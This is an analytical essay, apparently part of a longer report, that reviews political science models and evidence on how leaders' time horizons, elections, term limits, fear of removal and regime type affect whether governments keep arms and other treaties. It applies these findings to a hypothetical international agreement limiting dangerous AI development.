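Elections alone make cooperation harder because they shorten the leader's time horizon. They help only if voters are less likely to re-elect leaders who cheat and the leader cares enough about staying in office. In the table, the elected leader's advantage over a permanent ruler is small (0.48 against 0.50) and would disappear if voters cared a little less about the agreement.

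The published paper also describes how elections can harm cooperation. If voters mostly remember recent events, leaders in both countries may "collude" to win re-election at their countries' expense. Term limits may help in that case. In arms control, two presidents campaigning on the same agreement might each overlook the other's suspicious activity until after their elections, to avoid a public dispute that would spoil the agreement.

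### Leaders in their last term

Whether a last-term leader complies depends heavily on φ, the weight on life after office. The later model in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) assumes that leaders still care how their country fares after they leave. A last-term president then behaves exactly like an autocrat who can never lose office, because both still fear the partner's retaliation but don't have to fear the voters. With the scores above, both comply when *d* is at least 0.50, while a leader who can still win re-election complies from about 0.42. The threshold for a leader in the first of two permitted terms falls in between.

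Their model is about war, which they treat as a violation of peaceful relations. They set out to explain the results of their 2014 study of 177 countries since 1816, which found that pairs of democracies whose leaders could stand again fought each other less than pairs of autocracies or mixed pairs. But if a binding term limit applied to at least one of the two democratic leaders, the pair was as prone to conflict as an autocratic or mixed pair. Under two-term limits, conflict was more likely in the second term than in the first. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2012), in *War and the Re-election Motive*, studied military disputes involving 48 democracies with term limits between 1976 and 2000, and also found that leaders who could not run again were more likely to start them.

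The contrast between first and second terms is the most useful part of this evidence because the shared norms of compromise that some researchers credit for peace between democracies presumably don't vanish when a president wins a second term. But second-term presidents also have more experience and have already won twice, so the loss of electoral discipline may not account for the whole difference.

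A secret violation is also less attractive to a last-term leader than an attack, because a covert programme usually takes years, while an attack may bring its gains within weeks. The main danger in a last term is therefore a violation that is already close to success, for instance because an earlier government left behind chips, staff and a nearly finished design.

In the 2017 model, a democratic leader who expects the other side to cheat will also cheat, partly because voters would punish a leader who let the country be exploited. An agreement between a democracy and an autocracy is therefore only as secure as the autocrat's incentive to keep it. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, elections could discipline only the American leader.

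### Patient parties bargain harder

Fearon argues that long time horizons make it harder for governments to agree on terms, a problem the simple Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each waiting for the other to give in. Once they settle on a deal, they play a repeated game in which either can cheat.

A state that cares a lot about the future sees a large prize in getting the better deal, since it will enjoy the difference for many years. It also loses little by waiting. Both effects make it hold out longer. If the states do not agree at once, the expected delay in the simplest version is

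(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *x* and *y* are what the first state gets from its better and worse deals, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. If *x* is 0.7, *y* is 0.3 and both costs are 1, the expected delay is a little over three years at a discount rate of 5%, and about seven months at 25%. As *r* approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

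The parties also delay longer when they expect the agreement to matter for longer. Governments negotiating an AI halt meant to last for decades would have more reason to fight over every clause than governments negotiating a two-year pause. Fearon thinks such bargaining helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union raced for so long early in the Cold War, even though each could expect to face the other for many years.

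Hard bargaining can also affect later compliance. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one because the side with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. In the earlier example, with a discount rate of 25%, cutting that side's yearly benefit from 0.5 to 0.3 would reduce the longest detection delay at which it would still comply from 2.8 years to 2.3.

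A quick signature may therefore come from an impatient leader who wanted the benefits soon, or from a state that does not intend to comply. Fearon points out that when states expect nobody to enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over it, and one of them may concede the better terms at any time without intending to honour them. Serious negotiations tend to happen where enforcement already looks feasible, so past arms agreements may overstate how well governments would keep an agreement that is much harder to verify.

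### Why governments facing elections sign weak treaties

Elections can also affect how strict a treaty is. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, model a government that negotiates an environmental treaty, including the sanction for breaking it, and then faces an election whose winner decides whether to comply. The election is between a "green" party, which finds compliance less burdensome than the median voter does, and a "brown" party, which finds it more burdensome.

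Suppose compliance costs the green party 7, the median voter 10 and the brown party 13. The size of the sanction then decides who benefits at the polls:

- With a sanction of 14, both parties would comply. The treaty is strong, and voters have no reason to prefer either party on this issue.
- With a sanction of 11, only the green party would comply. The median voter would rather comply than pay 11, so the treaty helps the green party.
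- With a sanction of 9, again only the green party would comply. But now the median voter would rather pay, so the treaty helps the brown party.

The party in office can gain an electoral advantage by negotiating a treaty that its opponent would handle in a way voters dislike. If it cares enough about winning, it always chooses a weak treaty, one that a later government might break, even though, in the model, any treaty worth signing ought to be strong. Governments also promise more than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that the promises will be broken.

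The theories conflict on that last point. *Elections and Political Polarisation* (Spycher, 2024) uses a different model and finds that a green government often has to moderate its ambitions to stay electable. Battaglini and Harstad describe their empirical evidence as preliminary. According to Newswise, it covers 151 countries and 31 major environmental agreements signed between 1976 and 2001.

Leaders with short horizons may also sign treaties to restrain their successors. A government may want future governments to behave responsibly while putting off the burden itself. Harstad and Kessler, in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, find that more countries join an environmental agreement when governments have this present bias, especially when politics is unstable and polarized. This fits experiments by Hafner-Burton and colleagues, in which patient people were more reluctant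 to sign a deal their country might break. A treaty could therefore have many signatories because governments expected their successors to bear the burden.

### Evidence from trade, investment and the environment

Most of the direct evidence on leaders' time horizons and treaties comes from economic and environmental agreements, and much of it concerns what governments sign. In *Thinking Ahead*, Blake (2013) argues that international investment agreements, which protect foreign investors, make a government's promises more credible by worsening the consequences of breaking them, but also restrict its freedom to make policy. He argues that governments resolve this trade-off differently depending on their time horizons. A government that expects to last has reason to guard its freedom because it will have to live under the restrictions, whereas one that expects to fall soon can leave them to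 its successor. If so, a government that accepts strict terms does not necessarily have a long time horizon.

*Term Limits and Environmental Treaty Commitments* (DiLorenzo and Stone, 2021) suggests that accountability to voters can promote participation in environmental treaties, contrary to the worry that elections make leaders favour the present and neglect environmental cooperation. This is consistent with Conconi and Sahuguet's model, although joining a treaty is much easier than complying with it.

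These findings carry over to secret weapons work only in part. Conconi and Sahuguet's discipline depends on voters knowing what the leader did. Suppose a leader wins re-election 70% of the time after complying and 30% of the time after voters learn of a violation. If there is only a 20% chance that they learn of a covert programme before the election, the leader's chance of winning after cheating is 62%. The electoral penalty has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 8. (Whether voters would punish a violation that made their country stronger is a separate problem.)

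The repeated game also assumes that cheating today leaves the next round much as it was. This is reasonable for tariffs, because a country that breaks a trade agreement gains some sales and its partners can still retaliate next year. A successful weapons programme may make retaliation too dangerous, and an AI programme that produced a decisive lead could leave rivals unable to retaliate at all. In that case, the threat of punishment would not deter even a leader who expected to stay in office for a very long time.

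Enforcement also depends on how narrowly a punishment can target the cheater. *Time horizons and multilateral enforcement in international cooperation* (2004) argues that states cannot enforce a multilateral agreement by retaliating in kind if its benefits reach everyone regardless of who contributes. A country can raise tariffs against a single trade partner, but if it responds to another country's emissions by increasing its own, it harms every other country too. Arms agreements between two rivals are closer to trade, since each can rearm against the other. A worldwide limit on dangerous AI is closer to climate policy, because a government that resumed development in retaliation would increase the danger for everyone, including itself.

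Battaglini and Harstad's result may not apply to arms agreements. They stress that environmental agreements usually lack effective enforcement, while trade and arms control agreements are much more specific about enforcement. The mechanism could still apply, since a party that wants to look tough on defence might prefer an arms treaty with mild penalties, but their evidence doesn't show that it does.

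The last-term effect is better supported in security affairs because the evidence for it comes from military conflict. But that evidence may not apply to covert programmes, which, unlike attacks, work only if the other parties don't notice them. The trade and environment research is more informative about why leaders sign weak commitments than about when they would secretly break strong ones.

### Are autocrats more patient because they rule longer?

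The common argument that autocrats should be more reliable treaty partners than elected politicians combines several claims, not all of which hold up. According to this argument, autocrats can plan for decades, while elected politicians think only about the next vote.

Some autocrats can expect a long tenure, especially those who have already survived for many years, but a dictator who took power last month may have less time left in office than a popular prime minister. Long expected tenure would also lower only h, not δ. A secure autocrat has more reason to fear the partner's retaliation, but he lacks the extra reason to comply that a re-electable leader has. In the 2014 conflict data, the most peaceful pairs were pairs of democracies whose leaders could run for re-election. If long tenure mattered most, pairs of autocracies should have been more peaceful than they were.

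Evidence on domestic policy also counts against the idea that leaders become more public-spirited with time in office. Melnick and colleagues studied 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, controlling for differences between countries and years and for the size of the group whose support the leader needed. The longer leaders had been in power, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provided, and the larger the share of benefits that went to their supporters through channels such as corruption. This was true of both democratic and autocratic leaders.

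These changes were small compared with the differences between types of government, and they concerned matters such as fair access to public services and freedom of assembly, not defence policy. They still suggest that a secure leader may use that security to take more for himself and his supporters. A leader who does so might care less about how sanctions would hurt ordinary people.

The claim is most plausible for an autocrat who faces little risk of removal, perhaps because a strong party supports him. He might well turn down a fast programme, like the patient leader in the earlier example, but his security would make a slow one more attractive.

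## What a leader stands to lose with office

The exit hazard measures how likely a leader is to lose office, but not what happens to the leader afterwards. A defeated prime minister may write memoirs and give paid speeches, while a deposed dictator may end up in exile, in prison or dead. Regime security covers both how safe a leader and the ruling group are from removal and what they would lose if removed.

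In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) finds that the way leaders lose office significantly affects their later fate. He separates leaders who leave through ill health, those who leave in a regular manner, such as after an election, and those whom rivals remove in an irregular manner, such as by a coup.

A secure leader can have more at stake than an insecure one. Suppose a prime minister has a 25% chance each year of losing office and would lose 10 units by retiring. A dictator has a 5% chance each year but would lose 200 units because his successors would kill him. The prime minister's expected loss is 2.5 units a year and the dictator's is 10. An act that raises each leader's chance of removal by five percentage points adds 0.5 units to the prime minister's expected loss and 10 to the dictator's.

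The weight a leader puts on life after office, φ, doesn't measure what the leader stands to lose with office. A leader who cares a lot about those years and expects to spend them in prison has even more reason to stay in power.

### Why harsh fates make concessions harder

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) build a formal model of war in which leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their tenure and when losing office is less punishing.

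Suppose a leader loses 10 by conceding and 30 by fighting. Conceding also raises the chance of removal from office by 20 percentage points, while fighting leaves it unchanged. If the leader would lose another 10 on removal, the expected loss from conceding is 12, so the leader concedes. If the leader would lose another 200, the expected loss is 50, so the leader fights. Debs and Goemans found that their theory predicted war involvement among different types of autocracy. They also use it to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, since democratic leaders fare relatively well after losing office.

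In arms control, the closest equivalent to such a concession is probably for a government under suspicion to open its sites and admit what it did. A leader who risks nothing worse than retirement can accept the embarrassment, but one whose officers might see the admission as weakness and kill him may keep refusing inspectors long after the programme has begun to do the country more harm than good.

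*Peace through Insecurity*, by Chiozza and Goemans, found that leaders with a higher risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, contrary to the old idea that leaders start foreign conflicts to save themselves at home. The data cover 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, with one entry per leader per year, of which 7,776 were complete enough to use. Because a looming crisis may itself weaken a leader, the study estimated both relationships together, and it found that a higher risk of crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. Democracies started fewer crises overall, apparently because their leaders were less secure.

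That analysis counts an election defeat and a coup as the same event. In their 2011 book *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans argue that leaders who expect to be removed by regular means, such as an election, have much to lose from a conflict and little to gain, and that the reverse is true for leaders who expect a coup or revolution. If they are right, a ruler who expects a coup might be especially likely to violate an arms agreement, but an unpopular president facing an election is not.

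### Gambling for resurrection

The idea that a leader who is about to fall has little more to lose goes back to Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. They wanted to explain why a leader might carry on with a war that is going badly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The leader knows much more about a foreign conflict than the public does, so the public can't tell whether going to war was a sensible decision at the time.
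2. The public therefore judges by results and removes leaders whose wars fail. This discourages reckless wars, although it sometimes costs a leader who made the best possible decision his or her job.
3. Once a war is going badly, ending it means losing office.
4. Continuing gives the leader some chance of a recovery, and the public can't remove the same leader twice. The leader fights on, even though a well-informed public would stop the war.

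Other researchers extended the argument to the decision to start a conflict. Chiozza and Goemans call the punishment "truncated" because a leader who expects to lose power next month can lose at most a month in office.

The same reasoning can apply to a violation. Suppose a leader could break an agreement with a 30% chance of success, and the outcome would be clear within a month. The leader is certain to keep office if the violation succeeds and to lose it if the violation fails. To the leader, staying in office is worth 100, a comfortable retirement 0, prison −50 and death −200.

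| Leader | Chance of staying in office after complying | Value of complying | Value of violating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, would retire | 90% | 90 | 30 | Complies |
| About to fall, would retire | 10% | 10 | 30 | Violates |
| About to fall, would retire after complying but go to prison after a failed violation | 10% | 10 | −5 | Complies |
| About to fall, would die either way | 10% | −170 | −110 | Violates |

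These results do not depend on impatience, because everything happens within a month. Discounting the future by 5% or 25% a year would hardly change the figures, and all four leaders could be equally patient. The impatient leader in the earlier fast programme would have complied if the penalty had come in the same year as the gain. But a faster penalty would not deter the second leader in the table if it can only take away an office that he or she will probably lose anyway. The prospect of prison deters the third leader because it makes life after a failed violation worse than life after compliance. It would not deter the fourth, who expects to die in either case.

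Downs and Rocke's version relies on the public knowing less than the leader. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that a leader may gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model, a leader stays in office if more than half of a group of *n* people support him or her. Each person's chance of doing so rises with the outcome of the dispute, *x*, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In the simplest case, where the chance of support equals *x*, the leader's chance of survival is about

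Φ[√*n* × (*x* − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With 200 people, an outcome of 0.4 gives the leader an 8% chance of survival. A coin toss between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average outcome but gives a 25% chance, so the leader prefers the coin toss. At an outcome of 0.6, the leader has a 92% chance of survival, and a coin toss between 0.5 and 0.7 would cut it to 75%.

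A leader with no particular taste for risk may therefore seek risks when things are going badly and avoid them when things are going well. Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany at the end of 1916. Its political leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

The gamble fits a war better than a covert programme, because a slow programme can't save a leader in time and the leader can't gain popularity from a secret success until they reveal it. It seems more relevant when a programme is close to success, or when other governments have found it and demand that it stop. The leader then resembles Downs and Rocke's leader in a failing war, because stopping would mean admitting failure and carrying on might still produce the weapon.

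### How established autocrats get away with failure

A very secure leader may also take risks, for the opposite reason. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, extend the model by Melnick and colleagues in which autocrats gradually replace the supporters they don't trust. In the new version, leaders sometimes get an opportunity to start a dispute with another country. A leader takes it if

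*V* ≥ *O* × (*S*₀ − *S*₁),

where *V* is how much the leader personally values the dispute, *O* is the value of holding office, *S*₀ is the chance of surviving in office without the dispute and *S*₁ is the chance of surviving with it.

Suppose *O* is 100. A new autocrat whose chance of survival would drop from 80% to 60% starts a dispute only if it is worth at least 20 to him. An established autocrat whose chance would drop from 99% to 97% needs it to be worth only 2. A leader gambling for resurrection, whose chance would rise from 20% to 30%, has a threshold of −10, so he starts the dispute even if he mildly dislikes the idea.

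An established autocrat is safe because his remaining supporters couldn't count on the same rewards under a successor. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, after more than a decade as president, and lost the war that followed, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings against him. Democratic leaders stay vulnerable however long they serve, because they reward their supporters mostly with policies that benefit everyone, and those supporters have less to lose by switching to a rival. The British prime minister Anthony Eden resigned after the failed Suez operation of 1956, less than two years after taking office.

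Valenzuela Correa and Smith compared these predictions with data on military disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New leaders of democracies and autocracies had similarly low chances of getting into a dispute. The chance then fell slightly with time in office for democratic leaders and rose for autocrats, most clearly for disputes they started themselves.

The leaders in this model consider only the current period, so patience does not explain the established autocrat's behaviour. Longer tenure therefore has two opposing effects on treaty compliance. It gives an autocrat more years in which to suffer from the other parties' retaliation, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also makes that retaliation less likely to remove him from office. Sanctions that would bring down a new dictator might be expensive for one who has ruled for twenty years without removing him.

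I would not read too much into the rising line in the data, though.

Insecure autocrats lose office early, so those who serve longer may be a different kind of ruler and might have started more disputes from the beginning, given the chance. The two models also disagree about democracies. Debs and Goemans hold that how a war ends has relatively little effect on a democratic leader's tenure, whereas Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect a bad outcome to be especially dangerous for such a leader.

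### When a weapon protects a ruler and when it endangers him

A ruler who fears a violent end may see a forbidden weapon as insurance, because it could deter an invasion or foreign support for rebels. But if the weapon is discovered, sanctions can leave him with less money for the officers and officials who keep him in power, and the discovery may provoke the attack he feared.

Suppose a programme has a 50% chance of producing a weapon and a 40% chance of leading to sanctions, which would raise the ruler's chance of violent removal by 15 percentage points. If he counts removal as a loss of 200, the expected loss from sanctions is 12. If he mainly fears invasion, the weapon might lower his chance of removal by 20 points. The expected gain from the programme is then 20, so he violates the agreement. If he mainly fears a coup, the weapon might lower that chance by only 5 points. The expected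 gain is then 5, so he complies.

A harsher fate after losing office increases both figures by the same proportion. The decision then matters more to the ruler, but whether he is more likely to violate the agreement depends on where he thinks the threat comes from. AI might differ from a nuclear weapon here, since a ruler could also use it against opponents at home. Timing also matters, because a weapons programme endangers him as soon as anyone discovers it but doesn't protect him until the weapon works.

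In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Libya in 1986, and each attack strengthened the ruler's commitment to getting a nuclear weapon. But Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both gave higher priority to wars with neighbours and challenges to their own rule.

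### Libya and the fate of Gaddafi

Libya joined the NPT in 1975, six years after Gaddafi took power, and secretly sought nuclear weapons while remaining a party. The programme went badly. Gaddafi had dismantled much of the Libyan state so that nobody could challenge him, which left few institutions able to run a complex technical project. According to the Good Authority article, some staff missed work because of the commute, and others because they had taken second jobs to supplement poor salaries. Gaddafi had no realistic idea of how long it would take to build a bomb.

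During the 1990s, Muammar Gaddafi pursued both nuclear weapons and a return to the world economy. Falling oil income had forced him to set priorities, and he was increasingly worried about opposition at home. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, he publicly gave up the programme. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. His decision is consistent with a ruler fearing his own population more than an invasion, although the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 had presumably also made the foreign threat more vivid.

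An uprising began in eastern Libya in February 2011. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and American, British and French forces began bombing Gaddafi's troops as they closed in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. NATO then took over the campaign. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

North Korea and Iran soon pointed to Libya in defending their nuclear programmes. In March 2011, within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give way. North Korean state media cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein after a nuclear test in January 2016. In 2017 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said that the lesson of Libya was, unfortunately,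 never to give up nuclear weapons.

These statements are weak evidence that what happened in Libya changed any government's policy. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, and both it and Iran had an obvious interest in citing Libya to justify what they were already doing.

There is also a good case that disarmament did not cause Gaddafi's fall. The revolt started at home, a month after a popular uprising toppled Tunisia's president and days after another toppled Egypt's. A nuclear weapon is of little use against rebels in one's own cities. Gaddafi also had no weapon to give up in 2003. If he had kept the programme, he might well have faced eight more years of sanctions, or an earlier attack, and still had no bomb in 2011.

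The main reply is that Gaddafi fell because of the air campaign as well as the revolt. Without foreign bombing his troops might have retaken Benghazi, and the United States, Britain and France would probably have been much more reluctant to bomb a country with nuclear weapons. This seems right about a finished weapon, but Libya's programme was so weak that it's doubtful Gaddafi could have had one by then. So he probably gave up little protection in the deal that he could have obtained without it. A ruler with a more capable programme would have reason to think a similar deal would give up more.

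George W. Bush and Tony Blair negotiated the deal with Gaddafi, but both had left office by 2011, when Barack Obama and David Cameron ordered military action in Libya. A ruler who can expect to stay in power for decades may therefore doubt an elected leader's promise of safety, however sincere, because successors who never made it will have to decide whether to keep it.

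## Which leaders can be punished at home for cheating

A leader who wants to stay in office has a reason to keep an agreement if breaking it would mean losing office. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the harm a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. James Fearon introduced the idea in 1994 to explain why public threats can work in a crisis. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to people who may be able to remove him. Later researchers applied the idea to treaties, and many concluded that democracies make more reliable partners because voters can remove a leader far more easily than a dictator's subjects can.

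### The argument that democracies comply more

The argument needs four premises:

1. Citizens learn of the violation.
2. They disapprove of it.
3. They can remove the leader responsible.
4. The leader knows all this when deciding whether to cheat.

The argument needs all of its premises to hold at once, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the first three holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, a leader would lose office for a violation only about a third of the time.

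A leader who runs a covert programme is trying to keep citizens from finding out about the violation. Citizens can punish the leader only if they learn of it while the leader is still in office. After that, they can punish the leader's party, but not the person who made the decision.

Premise 3 holds better in some democracies than in others. A prime minister can lose a confidence vote in an afternoon, but American voters can remove a president only at the end of a first term, and the Senate has never convicted an impeached president.

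Premise 4 can fail because leaders misjudge the odds. It is also hard to test because leaders who expect to lose office for cheating will mostly avoid it, so researchers will see few leaders punished.

Voters do seem to punish leaders for broken threats. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans thought less of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. But voters may judge cheating differently, because a leader who cheats a rival may gain a great deal for the country, while one who backs down usually gains nothing. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use only. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada saw it as a breach of their understanding and cut off nuclear cooperation. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi became more popular at home.

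According to *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014), the bomb has often been popular in France and Pakistan as well. The paper mentions Matthew Kroenig's argument that democracies may even be more prone to seek nuclear weapons, because their governments have to listen to the groups that want them.

### When voters would like to cheat but sack the cheater anyway

McGillivray and Smith (2000) point out in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* that most explanations of audience costs leave out why citizens would punish a leader for breaking an agreement that they wanted broken too. Their answer is leader-specific punishment, in which other states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but only while that leader remains in office. Citizens can then end the punishment by choosing a new leader.

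The model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different scores from Axelrod's. Each country gets 3 when both cooperate and 2 when both cheat, and a country that cheats a cooperating partner gets 4 while the partner gets 1. After every round, the citizens of each country see what happened and decide whether to replace their leader. Replacing the leader reduces their payoff by *K*, which is small when they can do it in an election and larger when removing a dictator may take an uprising or a civil war. A leader gets the same national payoff as everyone else, plus a personal benefit *O* for each round in office.

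Take the citizens first. If they keep a leader who has cheated, they get 2 instead of 3 in every later round. They do better by replacing the leader if

*K* ≤ (3 − 2) × *d* / (1 − *d*),

where *d* is again the weight of each round relative to the one before. If *d* is 0.8, they will pay up to 4 to be rid of a cheater. McGillivray and Smith call a leader accountable if *K* is below this limit.

An accountable leader who cheats gains 1 now and loses *O* in every later round. He or she therefore complies if

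gain from cheating once ≤ *d* / (1 − *d*) × *O*.

This is the earlier condition for cooperation, with the value of office in place of the country's loss. With these scores, *d* must be at least 1/2 under ordinary permanent retaliation against the whole country. If the leader stands to lose office instead, and values it at 10 a round, 1/11 is enough.

Easily replaced leaders can therefore make deeper commitments. At a *d* of 0.8, a leader nobody can remove resists a temptation of up to 4, while an accountable leader who values office at 10 resists one of up to 40. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the model to governments that choose how far to cooperate and can't observe each other perfectly, and reaches the same conclusion about depth.

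Citizens in this model may want their leader to cheat. If *K* is 0.5, the country gains 1 from one round of cheating, loses 0.5 by replacing the leader and then goes back to cooperating, so it is better off. The leader refuses because he or she would lose office. Voters might promise to reward a leader who made this sacrifice, but they would have no reason to keep the promise afterwards, and no foreign government would cooperate with a country known to reward cheating.

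### Where leader-specific punishment breaks down

The most impressive result, the figure of 1/11, requires more than an ambitious politician. It holds only if removing a leader burdens citizens very little, or if citizens are much more patient than their leader. If they are equally impatient, a *d* of 1/11 means that citizens will replace a cheater only when *K* is below 0.1, a tenth of what cooperation is worth to them in a single round.

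The other governments must also stick to punishing the leader alone, and citizens must know that they will. A Hoover Institution essay based on the same research complains that American policy often left this out, which gave people in the target country less reason to act. (Treaty clauses could make the promise explicit.)

Both leaders must also be accountable. If either is not, the required *d* returns to 1/2, because that leader has only the ordinary reasons to comply and the other leader knows it. Leader-specific punishment would not help sustain an agreement between the United States and China if nobody in Beijing could remove Xi without great difficulty.

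A decisive lead in AI would undermine punishment at home, as it would ordinary retaliation. Citizens remove the leader to raise their payoff from 2 back to 3. If the violation left the country better off without the agreement than with it, they would have no reason to accept even a small cost *K* to remove the leader.

Some evidence suggests that governments treat a new leader as a fresh start. Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after King Hussein failed to enforce sanctions on Iraq. They offered help within days of his death in February 1999, although his son Abdullah had changed very little. The European Union and the United States began lifting sanctions on Yugoslavia soon after Slobodan Milošević fell in October 2000. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, McGillivray and Smith (2004) looked for this pattern in trade data. Where trade between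 two countries had fallen well below its usual level, a change of autocrat tended to restore it. A change of leader in a democracy had much less effect, and such slumps were rarer between democracies.

These cases show that relations recover when a leader leaves office, but not that leaders complied because they feared being replaced. McGillivray and Smith's *Punishing the Prince* develops the theory further and applies it to sovereign debt, trade, sanctions and crisis bargaining. In most of these areas, the other side can see a breach soon after it happens, unlike with a covert programme.

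### Autocrats have audiences too

McGillivray and Smith assume that autocrats are hard to remove. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objected in 2008 that most dictators answer to somebody. Ordinary citizens may be powerless, but senior officials and officers can remove a leader if they can agree to do it.

Her argument depends on whether plotters can talk to each other safely. An official who wants the leader gone will act only if enough others join in, and sounding them out is dangerous when the leader runs the secret police. Nikita Khrushchev did not have that control over the KGB, and his colleagues secured its help before they removed him in 1964. Nearly all of them kept their posts. Members of Argentina's junta ousted three of their own presidents between 1976 and 1983. In a personalist regime, by contrast, the leader controls the security services and appointments, so officials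 risk their lives by plotting and may lose everything if he falls.

Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a leader would pay a price at home for bluffing, other states should take his threats more seriously and be less likely to answer with force. She estimated how often the target of a threat or attack would respond militarily:

| Regime making the threat | Chance that the target responds with force |
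|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party regime or monarchy run by a ruling family | About 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

The overall difference between democracies and autocracies came mainly from personalist and unstable regimes, but the estimates for several regime types overlap. Among the autocracies, only personalist regimes and those still in transition differed clearly from democracies.

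The study measures whether foreigners believe threats, which leaders make in public. Secret violations may fit its argument better in one respect, because senior officials are likely to know about a covert programme long before voters in a democracy would. Premise 1 is then easier to meet in a party-based regime. But those officials may have approved the programme, and they would be unlikely to remove a leader for carrying out their own decision.

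*Can you trust a dictator* (Chyzh 2014) comes closer to the question because it covers both whether governments sign treaties and whether they comply. Chyzh finds that most kinds of autocracy differ little or not at all from democracies. The exception is what she calls bossism, in which one person dominates the ruling party. These regimes are more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to keep them.

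Chyzh's results give good reason to expect worse compliance from China than from a democracy if Xi has become a boss, but little reason if the Communist Party can still restrain him. She also finds that every kind of government, including democracies, is more likely to sign and less likely to comply when the other side is led by a boss. The United States might therefore also be a less reliable partner if Xi is one.

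### Which leaders go after nuclear weapons

Most statistical studies had found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks argued that these studies missed the effect of regime type because they grouped very different dictatorships together.

They expected personalist rulers to want nuclear weapons more than other rulers do and to face less resistance in pursuing them. They reasoned that a dictator who fears invasion could build a strong army, but its generals might overthrow him. A nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who are much less likely to do so. Such a ruler also has no strong party or officer corps to object to the expense or the sanctions.

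*Making it Personal* measures personalism by combining the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether high office depended on his favour. By this measure, Stalin and Mao count as personalist, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin don't. The paper's 2012 draft covers 1946 to 2009 and uses two lists of nuclear programmes, because researchers disagree about when some began and ended. Personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years in power on one list and 7% on the other. For all other regimes, the figures were 2.7% and 2.1%.

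Personalist regimes may also differ from others in ways that would make any government want nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks therefore controlled for factors such as the number of neighbouring states, a rough guide to how dangerous a country's position is. They mostly avoided controlling for involvement in military disputes, because personalist rulers start more of them and the control would hide part of the effect of personalist rule. In the versions of the analysis that also controlled for military resources and wealth and left out very small economies, the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons were about five or six times as high for personalist regimes as for others.

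Those odds count every year of a programme, and personalist regimes are slow. On one list, Libya was pursuing a weapon for 33 years. Way and Weeks ran a separate analysis of when programmes started. In its first version, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as another regime to start one in a given year. The lists contain only 15 and 17 starts, and some of the estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Personalist rulers probably start more programmes, but much of the gap in the earlier odds may come from how long their programmes take.

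Outside pressure can weaken personalist rulers. Way and Weeks cite a 2010 study by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright, which found that sanctions destabilise personalist rulers more than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist rulers rely on income from abroad to pay their supporters. Another possible explanation is that party and military rulers risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home, which would make them look more resistant than they are.

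### Former rebels in office

Institutions may matter less than the people who run them. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) examined whether 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 had ever taken part in a rebellion against a state. They expected former rebels to prize national independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and be more willing to take risks. David Ben-Gurion, who led Israel when its nuclear programme began, had fought for the country's independence and concluded that it could not rely on outside powers to survive.

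Other things being equal, a former rebel's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year is nearly 25%, compared with about 4% for other leaders. Both estimates are for leaders who have spent no time in power without a programme, so they are much higher than the rates for leaders in general. In the 1980s, for example, former rebels pursued nuclear weapons in 8.4% of their years in office, compared with 2.2% for other leaders.

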